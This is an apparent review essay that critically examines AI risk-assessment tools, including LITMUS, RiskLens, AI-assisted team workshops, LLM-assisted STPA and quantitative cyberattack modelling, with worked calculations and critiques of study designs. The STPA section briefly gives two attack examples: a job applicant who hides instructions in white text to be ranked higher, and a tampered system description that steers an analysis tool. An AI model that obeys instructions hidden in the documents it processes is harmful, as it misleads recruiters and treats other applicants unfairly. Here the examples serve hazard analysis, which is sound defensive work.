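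Those sources don't contradict the risk, since a model can be accurate in normal times and fail when the market turns. Researchers also tend to publish papers about models that work, so a search on almost any technology will find reports of success. The anonymous description also omitted the important fact that the company was buying houses based on the forecasts. Tirupathi and colleagues advise users to specify the AI's tasks in the use case. This example suggests that users should also state what depends on the output.

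In the human check, three experts reviewed 50 records, each with a use case, a sub-claim, a retrieved passage and LITMUS's label for whether the passage supports the sub-claim. The majority judged that the sub-claim fitted the use case in 49 of 50 records. They judged the passage relevant in 38 of the 47 records where there was a majority, and the label correct in 42 of 49.

Even the majority view is uncertain, because on average two experts agreed on relevance 67% of the time and on the label 62% of the time. All three agreed on the label in only 22 records. The experts judged only individual passages, so the check does not establish whether LITMUS's final verdicts were right.

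### When nobody has written about a risk

FactReasoner distinguishes between evidence that supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undecided (a probability of about 0.5). LITMUS merges "undecided" with "contradicted", so a risk that nobody has studied gets the same verdict as one that studies have ruled out.

A search that finds nothing can be good evidence against a risk, but only if the search would probably have found something had the risk been real. Suppose a team thinks a risk is as likely as not to apply. With the positive wording, LITMUS found support for 98% of the real risks and 27.5% of the absent ones. If it finds no support for this risk, the probability that the risk applies falls to

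(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.725) = 0.03.

Now suppose the risk is so new that LITMUS would find support only 30% of the time even if the risk were real. The probability is then

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.725) = 0.49.

The team has learned almost nothing in this case, but the verdict is "contradicting" both times.

This rule works worst for risks that have never occurred. Tirupathi and colleagues give the example of multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. There is little literature on them, so LITMUS more often returned "contradicting" even when the risk applied. The researchers recommend reading such results as gaps in the evidence, but a user who sees only the verdict can't tell which results those are. LITMUS could fix this by showing "undecided" as a third verdict, since FactReasoner already calculates it.

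The test on 320 pairs could not have measured this problem, because all its real risks came from incidents that had already happened and been reported.

### How RiskLens ranks incidents

RiskLens searches for individual incidents and leaves the user to decide what to conclude from them. Its researchers collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies launch products. GPT-4o described every product and incident by eight features, choosing each feature's value from a fixed list.

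*RiskLens* scores each incident for a product with the formula

score = σ(β₁*m*₁ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β_text × similarity + *b*).

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature, and 0 otherwise. The β coefficients are weights that the program learned in training, *similarity* is the text similarity of the two descriptions, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

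The table applies the published weights to the job-ranking program and two invented incidents. In incident A, another recruitment program leaked applicants' CVs. In incident B, a loan program marked down people who had taken time off work to care for a relative.

| Feature | Weight | Incident A | Incident B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | match | match |
| Application domain | 1.058 | match | no match |
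| Scale of operation | 0.940 | match | no match |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | match | match |
| Output type | 0.762 | no match | match |
| Target user group | 0.650 | match | no match |
| Model class | 0.632 | no match | no match |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | no match | no match |
| Text similarity | 0.503 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Total before adding *b* | | 5.04 | 3.05 |

For incident A, the five matching weights add up to 4.685, and text similarity adds 0.503 × 0.7 = 0.352. The paper doesn't give *b*. If it were −4, the scores would be σ(1.04) = 0.74 for A and σ(−0.95) = 0.28 for B. The value of *b* doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every incident.

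Incident A ranks well above incident B, although B is more informative about the career-break harm. The eight features describe what a system is and where it runs, but not why it failed. The researchers later added 13 features, including the failure mechanism. In the expanded model, a match on failure mechanism has a weight of 0.356, while a match on deployment setting, such as both systems being web apps, has a weight of 0.839.

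The formula also can't rule out an incident because of a single difference. One participant in the user study pointed out that an incident about missing consent may be irrelevant to a company that already has its users' consent. In the expanded model, an incident that doesn't match on safeguards only misses a weight of 0.206, so it can still rank highly on its other matches. RiskLens shows five incidents by default, even if none of them is very relevant to the product.

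For each incident, a language model then writes an explanation, a scenario for the user's product and possible mitigations. RiskLens also shows ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change.

### GPT-4o as labeller and judge

The model's weights come from 50,000 product-incident pairs. GPT-4o rated every pair from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as contextual relevance and logical coherence. The researchers averaged the six ratings and rescaled the average, so that a 4 became 0.75. They then trained the weights to predict these values. A large weight for a feature therefore means that GPT-4o tended to rate pairs that match on it highly, not that incidents are more likely to recur in products that share it.

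The researchers compared RiskLens with a simpler program that ranks incidents by text similarity alone. They gave GPT-4o one incident from each program, without indicating which program each came from, and asked it to pick the one more relevant to the product's risks.

| Version of RiskLens | Products tested | Comparisons won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, eight features | Products left out of training | 212 of 246 | 86.2% |
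| Original, eight features | Products from November 2024 to June 2026 | 128 of 150 | 85.3% |
| Expanded, 21 features, with new judging criteria | Not stated | 224 of 245 | 91.4% |

Some of RiskLens's wins are easy to understand. For an email marketing tool, it chose an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program chose one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

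But GPT-4o assigned the features, supplied the training labels and picked the winners. RiskLens was trained on 40,000 of GPT-4o's ratings, with another 10,000 used for validation. The simpler program was trained on none, so a high win rate partly reflects how well RiskLens learned to match GPT-4o's ratings. The result for later products is useful evidence that the ranking still works as products change, since the share that were autonomous agents rose from 1% to 18% between the two periods. However, any bias in how GPT-4o rates relevance would carry over to the new products.

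The increase to 91.4% is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the judging criteria along with the model. The new criteria include jurisdiction and affected groups, and the expanded model has new features for both. To find out how much these features helped, the researchers would have needed to test the original model under the new criteria or compare the two models directly.

To check GPT-4o's judgement, one of the researchers compared the incidents in 50 random pairs from the original evaluation using the same criteria, and another verified the answers. The human choice matched GPT-4o's in 86% of pairs (95% confidence interval about 74% to 93%), with a kappa of 0.71. This is far better than the agreement between Farsight's raters, though picking the more relevant of two incidents is easier than scoring severity. The check would be more convincing if outsiders had rated the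 pairs independently, and it doesn't cover the new criteria used for the 91.4% result.

A language model that reads a shortlist of incidents and reorders it would be a stronger competitor than text similarity. The researchers mention this as a possible extension. They ruled out giving a model all 2,034 incidents at once because the text was too long for the model available when they designed RiskLens.

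### Twenty-one users and their risk plans

The user study involved 21 people with hands-on AI experience, including graduate students and researchers. Each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then explored the incidents in RiskLens and could revise their diagrams. Sessions lasted one and a half to two hours.

Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, which included completeness, clarity and confidence. One participant started with a list of risks and ended with a process that included brainstorming scenarios, setting priorities and planning mitigations. Another said that the first ratings had been a gut feeling and that the incident descriptions and sources made ratings easier to justify.

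These reactions are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. People who spend an hour or more thinking about a product's risks would probably improve their plans with a checklist too, and would expect a second draft to be better than the first. No independent expert rated the plans. The researchers acknowledge both limitations and don't attribute the changes to RiskLens alone. A rating that is easier to justify is not necessarily more accurate, especially if the five incidents on the screen are a poor guide to the product's risks.

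The participants' criticisms were perhaps more useful than their ratings. Participants wanted RiskLens to account for vulnerable groups, national laws, existing safeguards and how far a harm might spread. The researchers turned these requests into the 13 new features. They found that some features mattered much more than others to the relevance ratings, and that the weight for how a harm spreads was close to zero.

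### What the records leave out

LITMUS and RiskLens can only find risks that somebody has written down, and different groups write down different risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks developers described in the Hugging Face model cards that also supply RiskRAG, the 967 risks then listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which represented researchers' views, and 869 incidents of actual harm from the AI Incident Database.

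Developers write very little about risk. Most of the risk sections on these cards were still the unfilled template, and only about 2% of all the cards contained anything substantive about risk.

GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the Repository's seven categories. People had already labelled the Repository's own risks. The first row below combines two categories, and the researchers' figure there is the remainder after subtracting their figures for the other five.

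| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrate on bias and technical faults, which they can observe while testing a model. They seldom mention malicious use, although it accounts for more than a fifth of the incidents. One model card for a video generator lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which is much vaguer than describing a scam that uses a fake video of a real person. A tool that relies on model cards will therefore tend to under-report fraud.

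Small differences in the table are less reliable. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Repository, its sorting matched the human labels 83% of the time, and malicious use was among the categories it most often got wrong. The gap between 4% and 22% is probably real, but the gap between 17% and 22% could be partly due to sorting errors.

Rao and colleagues call the lack of attention to malicious use a blind spot because such harms are common among incidents. Yet they praise researchers for looking ahead to social and economic harms, which they say are rare among incidents because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. Both readings may be right, but the second implies that the incident database is a poor measure of how common a harm is. That makes the database a weaker standard for judging what developers and researchers overlook.

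*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four stages an incident must pass before it enters a database: someone must be able to detect the harm, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, and that record must be added to the database. If a type of incident has a 50% chance of passing each stage, only about 6% of cases reach the database, because the probabilities multiply. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media passes easily. An applicant who drops forty places in a ranking because of a career break sees only a rejection email, so the harm usually goes undetected. It could happen at a hundred companies without producing an incident for RiskLens to find.

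Slow harms are also hard to capture. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. Databases built from news coverage also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

The counts also don't give a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that such records sample what people disclose, not the systems in use. Thirty incidents with hiring software would be a high rate if a hundred companies used it and a low one if a million did. Trends over time are equally doubtful, because public interest in AI leads to more reports, while journalists may lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says the second effect is probably much stronger in the AI Incident Database.

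Even when an incident is recorded, the record may not show why the system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to establish causes. This limits the new "failure mechanism" feature in RiskLens, because GPT-4o has to infer the mechanism from a public description. Companies have the logs for their own systems but seldom share them. Mandatory reporting could give regulators better evidence, and the EU AI Act already requires some providers to report serious incidents. Such reporting would help less with harms the company may never notice, such as the career-break penalty.

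## An experiment on AI help in team risk workshops

RiskLens and the earlier tools serve one person at a screen, but companies often discuss a system's risks in a meeting. To study such meetings, Govers and colleagues ran 15 workshops in Cambridge, Oxford and London in June and July 2025, with 82 people in total. They used five workshops to help design an AI tool for teams, and the other ten to compare teams with and without it.

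Each group of four to seven people had an hour and 45 minutes. Participants imagined they were developers at a company with a new AI product. They listed the product's benefits, risks and mitigations as notes on Miro, a shared online whiteboard. The researchers call all three *impacts*.

### Two structured methods and a blank canvas

The researchers considered 30 structured methods for thinking about the future and chose two that commercial risk platforms already use.

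In the **Futures Wheel**, teams imagined that the product had become mainstream and filled in three rings of consequences. A consequence went into the first ring only if everyone found it plausible. For a chatbot, the first ring might contain lonely people talking to it every evening, the second those people seeing their friends less, and the third local clubs closing for lack of members.

In **Empathy Mapping**, the team picks a person the product affects and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Each team did this for someone they could easily relate to and for someone they couldn't.

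The control was free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas. In all three versions, teams first generated ideas and marked them as positive, negative or neutral. They then added related ideas and grouped them, and finally proposed mitigations for the risks.

### What the first five workshops changed

The five design workshops had 28 participants. Two groups worked without AI and then described the help they would have liked: an extra team member with ideas, an expert to refine ideas and a facilitator to organise them. The researchers built all three roles into a Miro sidebar, and three more groups tried it.

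This first version posted an idea on the board every five to seven minutes. The groups found that intrusive, and one participant called it "patronising". Reading the long notes also interrupted their discussions.

In the final version, the AI contributes only when someone clicks a button. One button gives a hint of three to five words about a gap on the board, and another suggests a complete idea. The researchers cut the maximum length of a suggested risk from 25 words to ten, added a search for related AI incidents and hid buttons that were irrelevant to the current stage. They didn't change the grouping feature because nobody had asked them to.

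### Ten teams and their raters

The ten evaluation workshops had 54 participants. Six teams assessed a companion chatbot that offers emotional support, and four assessed a medical system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. The chatbot teams covered all three methods with and without AI, while the kidney teams covered only the two structured methods, so there was one team for each combination of system, method and AI use.

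People signed up for workshops, and the researchers assigned them to groups that mixed company employees, researchers and students. The paper doesn't say that the assignment was random. In the chatbot workshops, 12 of the 15 people who had AI help came from computing or data science, compared with 9 of the 14 who didn't.

Five raters from a pool of 90 scored each impact. The pool was recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and consisted of people who used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering. Raters scored each impact on how plausible, probable, novel and easy to engage with it was, and on how specific it was to the product ("uniqueness"). They also scored the size of each benefit, the severity of each risk and the effectiveness of each mitigation. Their overall agreement was 0.71 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures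 how similarly people rank the same items.

Before and after each workshop, participants rated how much control they would have if they were responsible for the product, how anxious they would feel and how confident they would be in assessing its risks. They also rated how much oversight it would need and how comfortable they would be recommending it.

### Clear gains for the chatbot, few for kidneys

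The table gives total counts and average scores with standard errors.

| | Chatbot, AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney, AI | Kidney, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 ± 0.10 | 3.56 ± 0.05 | 3.70 ± 0.17 | 3.65 ± 0.09 |
| Probability of risks (1–7) | 4.83 ± 0.10 | 4.40 ± 0.06 | 4.88 ± 0.17 | 4.99 ± 0.08 |
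| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 ± 0.10 | 3.30 ± 0.04 | 3.51 ± 0.17 | 3.53 ± 0.07 |
| Uniqueness of risks (1–3) | 1.89 ± 0.11 | 1.87 ± 0.03 | 1.96 ± 0.18 | 1.75 ± 0.05 |
| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.67 ± 0.11 | 3.40 ± 0.05 | 3.85 ± 0.19 | 3.68 ± 0.07 |

Chatbot teams with AI produced 48% more impacts, but most of the extra ones were benefits and mitigations. The number of risks rose by only 20%, from about 27 per team to 32. Raters also scored these risks about 0.3 points higher on the five-point scales for plausibility, probability and severity. The plausibility of mitigations rose the most, from 3.31 to 3.94. Novelty and uniqueness hardly changed.

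For the kidney system, the significant gains in quality were in how specific the risks were and how effective the mitigations were. According to the paper's text, teams with AI produced 22% more impacts than teams without it, but the counts in its table (138 with AI and 98 without) give 41%. Mitigations made up three quarters of the increase, and the two teams with AI together found only four more risks than the two without.

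Across all the workshops, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that share also held for the chatbot teams, the AI wrote up to 60 of their 242 impacts, which could account for most of their 79-impact lead.

Using Empathy Mapping made about as much difference as using AI. Chatbot risks from Empathy Mapping averaged 4.03 for plausibility, compared with 3.72 for those from free-form brainstorming. The Futures Wheel did no better than free-form brainstorming on this measure, so the benefit depends on which structured method a team uses.

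People's feelings followed the same pattern as the quality scores. In the chatbot workshops, participants with AI help reported more control (2.89 against 2.04 out of 5), more confidence (3.80 against 3.03) and less anxiety (1.77 against 2.47). They were also more comfortable recommending the chatbot (2.74 against 1.97). None of these differences was significant for the kidney system.

Govers and colleagues count the lower anxiety as an improvement. Feeling less anxious may help a team that would otherwise feel overwhelmed, but an exercise meant to find dangers shouldn't necessarily leave people more comfortable with the product. The teams with AI also had more than twice as many benefits on their boards, which could explain why they liked the chatbot more.

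### Was medical expertise the reason?

The researchers explain the split by arguing that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. People who understand a product can pick out the good suggestions and build on them. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that the practitioners in the chatbot workshops all used companion chatbots themselves. By contrast, the participant table lists nobody from health or life sciences in the kidney teams, whose confidence in assessing risks averaged about 2 out of 5.

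The explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because it had no kidney team with medical expertise. A direct test would be to give the same tool to several teams of transplant specialists and several of software developers.

The raters didn't need a medical background either. If the AI helped a team find a subtle flaw in how the system ranks patients, a lawyer or an AI engineer might not have recognised its importance. The two products also differ in more than the knowledge they require, since one is a consumer chatbot and the other is a physical medical system that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. The experiment used only two products, so it can't show which difference mattered.

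The kidney results are also imprecise. If the standard errors are independent, the 95% interval for the effect of AI on the plausibility of kidney risks runs from about −0.3 to 0.4. This includes the chatbot's gain of 0.3, so AI may have improved plausibility equally for both products. The evidence for a difference between the products is stronger for probability, where the kidney interval (−0.5 to 0.3) excludes the chatbot's gain of 0.43.

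These intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers' statistical model includes the method and the AI but not the team. With hundreds of ratings, researchers can establish that one team's notes were better than another's, but not why. A talkative group or a good coordinator could have the same effect as the AI. If teams differed only for reasons unrelated to AI, the three chatbot teams with AI would still rank as the top three of six one time in 20, and the two kidney teams with AI would rank as the top two of four one time in six.

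### When teams asked for help

Teams mostly turned to the AI when they ran out of ideas or time. One participant said that nobody in the group wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas. Another noticed that people became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure, so turning to it late also has a drawback.

The grouping feature was popular throughout. Participants also liked the incident search, because real cases such as romance fraud made the risks more concrete. Several wanted AI to do more of the routine work, such as transcribing the discussion and putting notes on the board.

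Govers and colleagues therefore recommend different help at each stage:

- While a team is generating ideas, AI should check facts on request and give hints instead of complete risks. It should offer more only when the team is stuck.
- During grouping, it can sort the notes, find duplicates, correct errors and point out neglected themes.
- When the team is choosing mitigations, it can propose concrete solutions and unusual ideas for discussion.

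Their main reason for holding back AI help early on is that teams learn about their product by thinking through its consequences. This is a good reason even if a model could list those consequences better, since the developers will have to notice new problems later.

However, the advice about timing comes from what participants said and did, and the researchers didn't compare early help with late help. They also conclude that AI works better when it waits for a request, but the two versions of the tool differed in several other ways, including the length of the suggestions.

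The Futures Wheel experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that teams find more risks when they get more help at the start. Teams that began with the simulated agents' risks identified an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams that began with the practitioners' risks. Both groups averaged 5.2 in the first ring, so the whole difference was in the outer two rings.

But every team began with a list, so the experiment compares two lists and doesn't show whether a list is better than a hint or a blank wheel. The researchers counted and categorised the risks but didn't rate their quality. In the workshops of Govers and colleagues, the average plausibility of chatbot risks fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third. Counting risks may therefore make the extra ones in the outer rings look stronger than they are, though distant consequences are also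 harder for raters to judge.

### Do model suggestions narrow the range of ideas?

A language model may improve each person's ideas while making everyone's ideas more alike. Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung had people do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT and submit one idea each. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*, those with ChatGPT produced more original and useful ideas than those who worked unaided or with a search engine.

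In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the data by comparing the ideas with each other. The Mack Institute, where two of them work, reports in its summary *New in Nature* that ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

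Those people worked alone, whereas a team sharing one board would notice nine identical notes. The narrowing is a bigger problem across teams. If twenty companies use the same model to assess their hiring software, they may all overlook the same harm.

Govers and colleagues reply that their teams with AI produced more impacts with the same average uniqueness, which they take as a sign of diversity. But they measured uniqueness by whether an impact is specific to the product, not whether it differs from the other impacts, so a team that repeated one chatbot-specific risk many times would still score very well.

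It's also uncertain whether hints avoid the problem. In the experiments in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people given a list of strategies by a language model produced more similar ideas than people given a list of ideas or no help. The list of ideas made no significant difference while people had access to it. The workshop tool's hints are perhaps closer to strategies, because they name an area to explore. Their prompt gives the model ten examples of gaps, including privacy breaches and algorithmic bias, which could steer many teams towards the same familiar subjects.

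Better models and prompts may reduce the narrowing. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalyses four earlier studies and confirms the loss of diversity, but finds that the loss is usually smaller with newer models. Agents that deliberately explored different kinds of ideas came close to human diversity. In the *IDEAFix* (2026) experiments, however, prompting could make individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still converged on similar solutions, so asking several models may not help much.

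For AI risks, Zhou and colleagues compared the risks produced by their simulated agents and by simpler model-based methods with 244 risks from human practitioners. Only 108 of the human risks (44%) matched any that the models had produced. The researchers also report that their agents' risks were more novel than those from a single model, but they evaluated only risks that matched a human one, which excluded any that no practitioner had thought of.

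## Using language models to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is

A team with a long list of risks must decide which to address first. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to estimate and evaluate risks as well as identify them, as Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*.

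A tool can have a language model rate each risk, as RiskLens does, but a rating alone doesn't explain how the harm would happen. Engineers have two older approaches that explain this. In hazard analysis, they trace how a system could cause harm. In quantitative risk modelling, they split a harm into steps, put a number on each step and multiply the numbers. Language models can do part of the work in both.

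### FMEA: three scores and their product

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and list the ways each part can fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means that nobody is likely to notice in time. The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

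Suppose the job-ranking program sometimes treats a career break as a lack of experience. A team might score this 7 × 5 × 8 = 280. If the program also crashes now and then, the team might score that 3 × 6 × 1 = 18, because a crash delays the recruiter by a morning and everyone notices it. The team would therefore rank the career-break problem first.

A language model can suggest failures and scores in seconds, but it doesn't fix two problems with multiplying the scores. First, small differences in the scores can change the product a lot. Adding one point to each score raises it from 7 × 5 × 8 = 280 to 8 × 6 × 9 = 432. Second, multiplication treats rough ranks as measurements. A rare failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, which is less than the 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 for a common nuisance.

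### STPA: unsafe actions in a working system

FMEA looks for parts that fail. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. For the job-ranking program, it would go like this:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a qualified applicant missing out on a job for an irrelevant reason.
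2. It names the hazards, or states of the system that can lead to a loss. One is that the recruiter never reads a qualified applicant's CV.
3. It draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. The recruiter sets the criteria, and the program decides which thirty CVs the recruiter sees.
4. It goes through every control action and asks how that action could be unsafe.
5. It turns each unsafe action into a constraint, such as "adding a career break to a CV must not move it more than five places".

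The fourth step uses four fixed types. The table applies them to the action "put an applicant in the top thirty".

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The program leaves out a qualified applicant because of a career break |
| Present when harmful | It includes an applicant who hid instructions in white text |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It fixes the top thirty before the deadline for applications |
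| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps using an old job advertisement after the recruiter has changed it |

STPA gives a team specific events but doesn't estimate how often they happen. The team can then measure or estimate the likelihood of each event, which is easier than rating "bias" as a whole.

### A language model that fills in the slots

STPA is tedious, so researchers have started using language models for parts of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes some typical failures. A model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

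In their own tool, the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't accidentally skip one. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the code creates no slots for it. Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording and unverified standards. The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are gone or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them.

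Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on its own design, so the system it analysed was built on machine learning. The hazards included a model call that nobody logs, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They compared the output with 29 principles they had written for such tools, 21 on the analysis and eight on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the analysis principles and all eight software principles. A weaker pair of models covered 12 analysis principles and three software principles.

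A program counted a principle as covered if the text contained matching wording, so these figures measure which subjects came up, not whether the analysis was sound. The model's instructions could also contain the principles, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result, because in a separate test the tool raised the most AI-specific hazards when its instructions contained none of them.

Agreement between models was hard to measure. An early version of the tool matched items by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. Comparing items by meaning instead of by shared words raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of item. A claim that two models agree on a hazard analysis therefore means little unless the reader knows how the items were matched.

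None of the four main findings compares the tool with human analysts. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closer in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested their open-source software on real STPA models by engineers and researchers, and report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is more cautious about its own hazard-analysis tools, one of which also suggests ratings for severity and probability. In a limited manufacturing example, its workflow took less expert effort than a traditional workshop but produced a less complete list of hazards than experts working alone. This result doesn't show whether the suggested ratings are accurate, which is harder to test.

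### Multiplying the steps of a cyberattack

Quantitative risk models aim for an actual figure, such as the expected damage per year. The most detailed attempt with simulated experts comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one,

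expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

To succeed, the attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into the network, running code and moving to other machines. The model calculates the probability of success by multiplying together the probabilities of each step, given that the attacker completed the one before.

The researchers first used crime statistics, company reports and expert review to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. They then needed to know how each factor changes when attackers have AI of a given ability, defined by the hardest task it can solve in one of two security benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. There are no data linking benchmark tasks to factors such as the number of ransomware gangs, so someone has to estimate the relationship.

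Errors in these estimates compound. If an attack has five steps, each with a 0.5 probability of success, it succeeds with probability 0.5⁵ = 0.031. Overestimating each step by 20%, at 0.6, raises the result to 0.6⁵ = 0.078, about 2.5 times as high. With ten steps, the same error per step would make the result about six times as high. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but a single language model that estimates every step may well err in the same direction each time.

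### Nine people and five personas

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which needed 50 estimates from each person. They gave their estimates and reasons, discussed them in an online workshop and then made their estimates again.

The researchers simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. They used these *personas'* estimates for comparison in the ransomware scenario and as the figures for the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked all the estimates for implausible values.

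The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps matter more than the close match on probabilities because the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be about 3% of what it should be (0.3³ = 0.027). The actual gap in total risk was smaller but still large, and the human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' did.

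The human estimates are an imperfect benchmark. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts also made odd mistakes, sometimes predicting that a more capable AI system would help attackers less, although the prompt said that such a system could also do all the easier tasks.

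In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk even fell when attackers gained access to the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts' written reasons mentioned that unreliable AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, which is possible. Part of the fall, however, came from how they stated uncertainty. The researchers calculated the average of a quantity from its lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*:

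average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

Suppose the baseline estimates for the number of attacks are 1 (lowest), 2 (most likely) and 21 (highest). Their average is 5 if the most likely value gets four times the weight of each of the others. If a simulated expert thinks AI will increase attacks but gives a narrow range of 2, 3 and 4, the average falls to 3. The estimated risk drops by 40%, even though the expert raised the most likely value by half.

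Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help rank risks. Ranking is safer than using the exact figures only if the errors are similar across scenarios. In the espionage scenario, narrow ranges lowered the estimate, so that scenario's rank would be doubtful too.

### Testing estimates against something observable

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts more thoroughly. Fritz also worked on the SaferAI report, so this isn't a fully independent check. In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts make separate estimates, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz gave all these roles to language models.

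Nobody can observe the true probability that a ransomware attack succeeds, so the researchers first tested language models on a quantity with a known answer. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and had the models, prompted with five personas, predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while predicting the mean of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and real scores fell sharply and became negative on two benchmarks, so the models were evidently relying on prior information about the agents.

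This is good evidence that language models can interpolate between known results. But risk models often require extrapolating to AI more capable than any so far. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents shown to the personas.

The personas also gave poor ranges. The true score fell between their lowest and highest plausible values in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Discussion made the panel look more certain than it should. On the SaferAI scenario, it narrowed the gap between different personas on the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap between the same persona on different models only fell from 4.8 to 4.4. Agreement among five personas on the same model is therefore closer to one independent opinion than to five, and running a second company's model tests uncertainty better than adding a sixth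 persona.

Comparisons between models' estimates and people's are hard to interpret because people also disagree with each other. In a March 2025 study by Murray and four others, two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of the first panel's, so they must have been at least 11.6 points from the second panel's.

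For the SaferAI scenario, Lorenz and Fritz again found good agreement on probabilities and less on counts. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the human experts for the more capable AI systems, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mostly been too low in SaferAI's own test. The two teams used different prompts, but this difference in direction suggests that a team can't correct a model's figures by scaling them up or down by a fixed amount.

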